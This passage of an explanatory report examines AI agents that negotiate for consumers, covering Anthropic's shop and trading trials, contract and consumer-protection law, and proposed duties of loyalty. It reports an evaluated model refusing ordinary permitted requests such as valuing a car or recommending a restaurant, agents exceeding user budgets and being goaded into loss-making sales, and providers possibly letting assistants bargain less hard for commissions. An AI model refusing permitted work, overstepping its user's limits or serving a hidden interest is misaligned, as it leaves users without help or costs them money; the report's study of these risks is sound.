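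In an earlier experiment in the same office, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent ran a small shop and dealt with employees directly. They goaded it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The agent was an earlier version of the system, and the employees were bargaining for themselves and enjoying it. But they also worked at Anthropic, so a friendly workplace alone does not protect an agent from customers who set out to exploit it.

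Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. Few people would spend an hour writing instructions or checking an agent's work over $12, but they might take more care when buying or selling a car. Counterparties would also have more to gain from tricking the agent in a car sale. The company provided the $100 budgets, so participants may have spent them more freely than their own savings.

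All the agents were versions of Claude. This made the comparison between Opus and Haiku cleaner, but it leaves out what may be the usual case, where two users have assistants from rival companies. Models trained by the same company may share habits, such as when to split the difference, that make it easier for them to reach a deal. The gap between Opus and Haiku will also soon be out of date.

Anthropic built the agents, employed the users, conducted the interviews through its own model and analysed the results. It also sells both models, so it could benefit from a finding that the more capable one gets better deals. However, it published the estimates that failed to reach significance alongside those that did, and it warned about people losing out without realising it, which does little to promote its products. The price effects also agree in direction with the laboratory tests by Zhu and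 colleagues, who used several companies' models. The claim that users don't notice has less support from elsewhere, and an independent trial with a few hundred strangers would be more useful than another one among colleagues.

### Negotiating agents already in use

Outside experiments, the best-known users of negotiating agents are large companies. MIT Sloan names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, but gives no details of the results. Unlike a person selling a bicycle, a large company has staff who can set the agent's limits, and it makes enough similar deals to find out whether the agent is doing well. Its success would therefore be weak evidence that a consumer's assistant would represent the consumer properly. The supplier on the other side may also not have an agent.

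Some consumer services negotiate with businesses. *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) describes CarEdge, a car-buying platform whose tools include automated negotiation with dealers. The article is an opinion piece built around an interview with the company's chief executive, so it is evidence that the service exists, but not that it saves buyers money. The service also represents only the buyer, and the dealership is not another user with its own assistant.

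More general shopping assistants mostly don't bargain. Choudary (2026), in *Agents*, discusses Muse and Instinct, two recent products that search and compare offers for consumers and are meant eventually to make purchases for them. Choudary writes that Muse may learn a lot about what its user wants, but it mostly reaches merchants through catalogues, product feeds and websites. A travel assistant might learn that its user would leave a day early in exchange for a late checkout, but if the hotel publishes only fixed rooms at fixed prices, the assistant has nobody to offer that trade to.

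Hiring comes closer to having an agent on each side. The job site Indeed has one tool that applies for jobs for candidates and another that looks for candidates for employers. Choudary reports that Indeed temporarily paused the automatic mode of the candidates' tool after feedback from employers. These tools submit applications and find people to contact, but they don't negotiate salaries. Because Indeed supplies both, a candidate might reasonably wonder how hard their tool would bargain against the employer's.

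As of late 2026, no well-documented consumer product seems to have assistants that routinely negotiate with other users' assistants. The evidence for this is indirect, and a small service could easily have gone unnoticed. In August, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described true multiagent systems as "still in their infancy" and said that real-world dealings between agents would soon increase. At the end of November, Baronchelli's *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) still treated routine negotiation between different people's agents as the next stage.

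AI companies have begun to consider letting personal agents negotiate with each other over prices, customer-service disputes and even pay, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic is reportedly weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of the other agent.

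## Consumer protection: who is bound and who owes loyalty

Some assistants went over budget in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Suppose this happens in a real purchase. A user sets a limit of $500 for a phone that normally sells for $1,000, and the assistant agrees with the seller's agent on $900. The seller would expect that amount. The user would want to know whether they have to pay it, and whether the company behind the assistant owes them anything.

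### Whether the user has to pay

Most of the relevant American law is older than the technology. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state legislature except New York's has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start an action or respond to messages without human review. This definition is broad enough to include an AI assistant.

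Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. The user therefore can't escape the $900 deal just because they never saw it. The official comments explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They treat an electronic agent as a tool, and people are generally responsible for what their tools do. The commissioners foresaw software that learns from experience and devises its own instructions, and they expected courts to take those abilities into account when interpreting the definition of an electronic agent.

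Section 14 makes such contracts possible, but ordinary contract law still determines whether each one is binding. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* discusses what happens when an agent with only a general mandate exceeds it. If a human representative had agreed to the $900, a court would consider whether the seller could reasonably believe the representative had authority. A representative who breaks a private instruction can still bind the principal if the principal gave the other side good reason for that belief.

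A court that reasoned the same way about an assistant would probably favour a seller who didn't know about the $500 limit. A price 10% below the usual one would hardly make anyone suspicious. The seller's case would be weaker if the assistant had mentioned the limit during the negotiation, as some agents did in the laboratory. But if only the seller's agent had read that message, the court would also have to decide whether the seller knew about it.

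### Correcting an error

Section 10 of the act offers a way out of certain mistakes. The relevant rule, often cited as section 10(b), lets an individual cancel the effect of an error on these conditions:

- The individual made the error while dealing with another person's electronic agent.
- That agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it.
- On learning of the error, they promptly notify the other side and take reasonable steps to return what they received, without having benefited from it.

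Someone who accidentally orders ten phones from a shop's automated system could use this rule if the system never asked for confirmation. The user in the $900 case probably couldn't, because their own assistant made the mistake. The official comment says that the rule "applies only to errors made by individuals" and treats an electronic agent's error as a system error. Official comments aren't law, but the statute's wording supports this reading. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, one of the enacted versions, repeats that wording. Even a user who mistyped the limit as $5,000 would have difficulty using the rule, because they made the error while instructing their own assistant.

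Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reads the rule more generously. On this reading, a user may be able to repudiate a purchase their own agent made without giving them a chance to confirm, depending on the state and the facts. That would be sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule's text.

The user would have to rely on the general law of mistake. Broadly, an American court may release someone from a contract because of their own serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. This doesn't help a person who took the risk of the mistake, and the seller could argue that anyone who lets software negotiate unsupervised has accepted that risk. If the seller had used a prompt injection to manipulate the assistant, the user would have a much better case, because they could allege fraud.

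A European user might not need any of these arguments. Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive and similar British regulations, a consumer who buys goods online from a business can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so the user could return the phone no matter who had made the mistake. The right does not cover purchases from private sellers, such as a bicycle bought from a neighbour, or hotel bookings for specific dates.

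### Who bears the loss

If the sale stands, the user has paid $400 more than they allowed. They might recover part of that by reselling the phone. They would have to claim the rest from the company that provides the assistant, because the assistant has no money or legal personality.

In April 2026, Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the four accepted a duty to act as the user's representative. They put most of the risk on the user through accuracy warnings, warranty disclaimers and limits on liability. Premium tiers generally gave users more access and capacity, but not a better legal position. OpenAI's business agreement includes a clause expressly stating that neither party is the other's agent, which its consumer terms omit.

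These terms apply between the user and the provider, so they don't affect the seller's claim to the $900. The seller will probably get the agreed price, and the user will probably bear the loss because the provider will rely on its terms. Courts may refuse to enforce some of these clauses against consumers. A company that builds a specialised negotiating agent on someone else's model can also offer better terms of its own.

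Greenwood urges such companies to accept specific duties, such as asking the user before any purchase above a set amount, and to build the software so that it can't skip that step. A $500 limit on the payment card would be a crude version. It would block a larger payment but might not prevent the contract from being made, in which case the seller could still demand the money.

### The case for and against a duty of loyalty

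A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of a representative, such as a lawyer, to put the client's interests first. Greenwood divides it into loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure. The $900 phone case mainly involves a failure of obedience and care, since nothing suggests that anyone wanted the user to overpay. Loyalty is at issue when the provider gains from a bad deal.

For instance, a shop might pay the provider 3% of every sale. The provider would earn $15 if the user paid $500, $27 if the user paid $900, and nothing if the assistant walked away. The difference is trivial on one phone, but a provider with millions of users could earn a lot by making its assistant bargain slightly less hard. Users would have trouble detecting this, since even participants in Project Deal showed little sign of noticing when they got worse deals.

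Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* (2026) argues that this kind of invisible harm justifies a duty of loyalty for the developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and healthcare. It says that nothing currently requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. Consumer Reports' *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* similarly calls for agents that resist hidden kickbacks.

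Some evidence supports this worry. Groundwork Collaborative's *Lindsay Owens Asks "How Do We Stop AI Agents…"* cites a study from the University of Washington and Princeton. By Groundwork's account, AI agents were more likely to suggest expensive products and risky ones such as payday loans after ChatGPT began to carry adverts. Groundwork campaigns against corporate pricing practices, and the timing does not prove that the adverts caused the change.

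General consumer law already prohibits some disloyal conduct. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A provider that advertised its assistant as working only for the user while secretly taking commissions would be an obvious target for enforcement. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also forbid businesses to mislead consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce the British act with fines. The EU directive also bans undisclosed payments for a higher place in search results. If an assistant's recommendations count as search results, Stanford HAI's statement about disclosure is too broad for Europe.

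But these laws don't require an assistant to bargain hard. A provider that disclosed its 3% commission might comply with all of them and still have a reason to let the user overpay. A duty of loyalty would require more, but it remains a proposal.

*AI Agents are not ready* explains that the duty fits assistants badly because American agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an assistant does. The paper also argues that AI agents cannot fulfil the four fiduciary duties. This is a good argument against treating the software itself as a fiduciary, but a weaker one against imposing the duty on a company, since a bank can owe duties to its customers even though its computers cannot understand them. It would still be hard to decide which company is responsible when one firm's model overpays while following another firm's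 badly written instructions.

Another objection is that full liability as agents might be commercially unworkable for providers, a worry Greenwood accepts as legitimate. Providers could respond by withdrawing cheap assistants or refusing to let them negotiate. A general duty of loyalty would also create a conflict whenever one company's assistants represented both the buyer and the seller. Human professionals in that position usually need informed consent from both clients, if they may act at all. The situation could be common, because a handful of companies supply most models.

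Greenwood proposes that providers promise a limited set of specific duties by contract. Legal software companies already often agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent, because lawyers could not safely use their products otherwise. Under American case law going back to *United States v. Kovel* (1961), confidential communications can remain privileged when they pass through someone acting as the lawyer's agent. The example shows that providers can accept such duties, but it gives little reason to expect that they will offer them to everyone, because consumers have much less leverage than law firms.

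### Testing an assistant for loyalty

Greenwood also turned the duties into tests for the Loyal Agents initiative, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes as a collaboration between the lab and Consumer Reports. The tests consist of 40 consumer scenarios and seven business ones. In April 2026, Greenwood ran them on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Greenwood first gave the model a contract listing its duties and a file setting out what the user had authorised, such as purchases of up to $200 from approved sellers.

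Each scenario is a request, such as to buy AirPods from Amazon for $179. The model replies in text and buys nothing. Seven automatic checks look for particular behaviour, and a larger model, GPT-4o, judges whether the whole reply matches the expected one. For each check, the main results below count only the scenarios to which Greenwood considered it applicable.

| Check | Consumer scenarios passed | Business scenarios passed |
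|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement by GPT-4o | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| User can confirm or correct a transaction | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Sellers' payments don't influence the advice | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Websites' machine-readable terms respected | 4 of 4 | none applicable |
| Law comes before company policy | none applicable | 3 of 3 |
| Fair negotiation with another fiduciary | none applicable | 1 of 1 |

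In all seven consumer failures, the model refused a request it was expected to carry out. It declined to estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic and to recommend a restaurant, saying it had authority only to buy from certain sellers. An assistant with strict instructions to stay within its limits may refuse too many requests to be useful. The expected answer is debatable in one case, where the model refused to produce a credit report on a named man for a bank and nothing in the request showed that he had agreed to it.

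The perfect scores overstate performance. The refusals about the car and the restaurant passed the confirmation check because there was no transaction to confirm. One of the two consumer passes on sellers' payments went to a reply recommending televisions. That reply was supposed to disclose any affiliate relationships but did not do so explicitly.

In the scenario closest to two assistants bargaining, the only one involving another fiduciary, Greenwood told the model to negotiate with a seller whose agent also owed a duty of loyalty. The model answered with sensible principles, such as disclosing conflicts first, but no seller's agent replied, so it never had to keep to them under pressure to pay more. Greenwood acknowledges that the tests don't cover long interactions or prompt injection, and that the scenarios aren't representative of real use. The scenarios are more useful as a template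 for testing a finished product than as evidence that current assistants are loyal.

### Rules borrowed from lawyers and brokers

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate, citing two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. They said Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers protect a client's interests while also considering whether the outcome is fair. Anthropic declined to comment, according to 凤凰网. Another unnamed source said the company was studying norms for how models should deal with each other, though none of this amounts to a policy.

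Lawyers are an imperfect model for how honest an assistant should be. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to lie about material facts, but under the official comments, a party's stated position on an acceptable settlement ordinarily doesn't count as a statement of material fact. A lawyer might therefore be able to understate a client's limit without breaking the rules, a bluff that Anthropic's constitution seems to forbid. An assistant that followed the constitution could be at a disadvantage against one that behaved like a lawyer.

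An unnamed person close to Anthropic also told the newspaper that the company had explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. In the $900 case, a signed limit would give the user proof of what they had authorised. The user would have a stronger case against the seller if the seller had seen the limit before agreeing, since the seller could no longer claim to believe the assistant had authority to pay $900. But showing the seller the limit would reveal the most the user was willing to pay. A marketplace could avoid this by keeping the limit private and blocking any deal that exceeded it.

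Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents to stockbrokers and advisers in their account of Project Swap, the book-trading trial. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

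The best-price rule is easier to apply to shares, which have public quotes, than to used bicycles. An exam for agents would also have to keep up with frequent changes to the models, and a developer could train a model to pass it. The test of understanding addresses the main weakness that Project Swap found, and the trial's book rankings are already a simple version of it. A regulator would have to decide whether the agents scored well enough there to trade paperbacks, and how much better an agent should score before it negotiates a lease.

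### Cheap representation and better representation

A certificate would set a minimum standard, so some users would still have better agents than others. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the negotiation competition and is now at Harvard Business School, told the *Financial Times* that capable models could give expert help to people who never had the time to learn negotiation or the money to hire someone. But if the strongest agents go mainly to people with the most resources, she said, they could widen existing inequalities in bargaining power.

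Both effects can occur in the same sale. In the bicycle example, the seller would accept €80 and the buyer would pay up to €120. Suppose they would settle on €100 if they haggled in person. If the seller then gets an excellent assistant, an unassisted buyer would pay €115, while a buyer with a basic assistant would pay €108. The basic assistant saves the buyer €7, but the buyer still pays €8 more than when neither side had an assistant. These figures are invented, but they show why evidence that basic assistants help their users wouldn't settle the dispute.

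The hopeful view is stronger when the other side is an institution. A hospital or an airline already has trained staff and standard procedures, while the patient or passenger usually negotiates alone. Even a mediocre assistant could narrow that gap, unless the institution improves its own agents just as quickly. Two private individuals who used to haggle on roughly equal terms have less of a gap to close, and assistants could more easily create a new one between them.

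A duty of loyalty would not remove this difference, because a provider can loyally represent one user with a weak model and another with a strong one. The equal budgets in the DeepMind proposal would not remove it either, because the agents would still differ in quality. Greenwood's contractual approach could add a second inequality. Under it, providers could sell "agency-grade" service, with explicit duties of loyalty, care and obedience, to anyone as a premium product at a market price. People on the cheapest tier might then have an assistant that bargains less well and whose provider has not promised to put their interests first.
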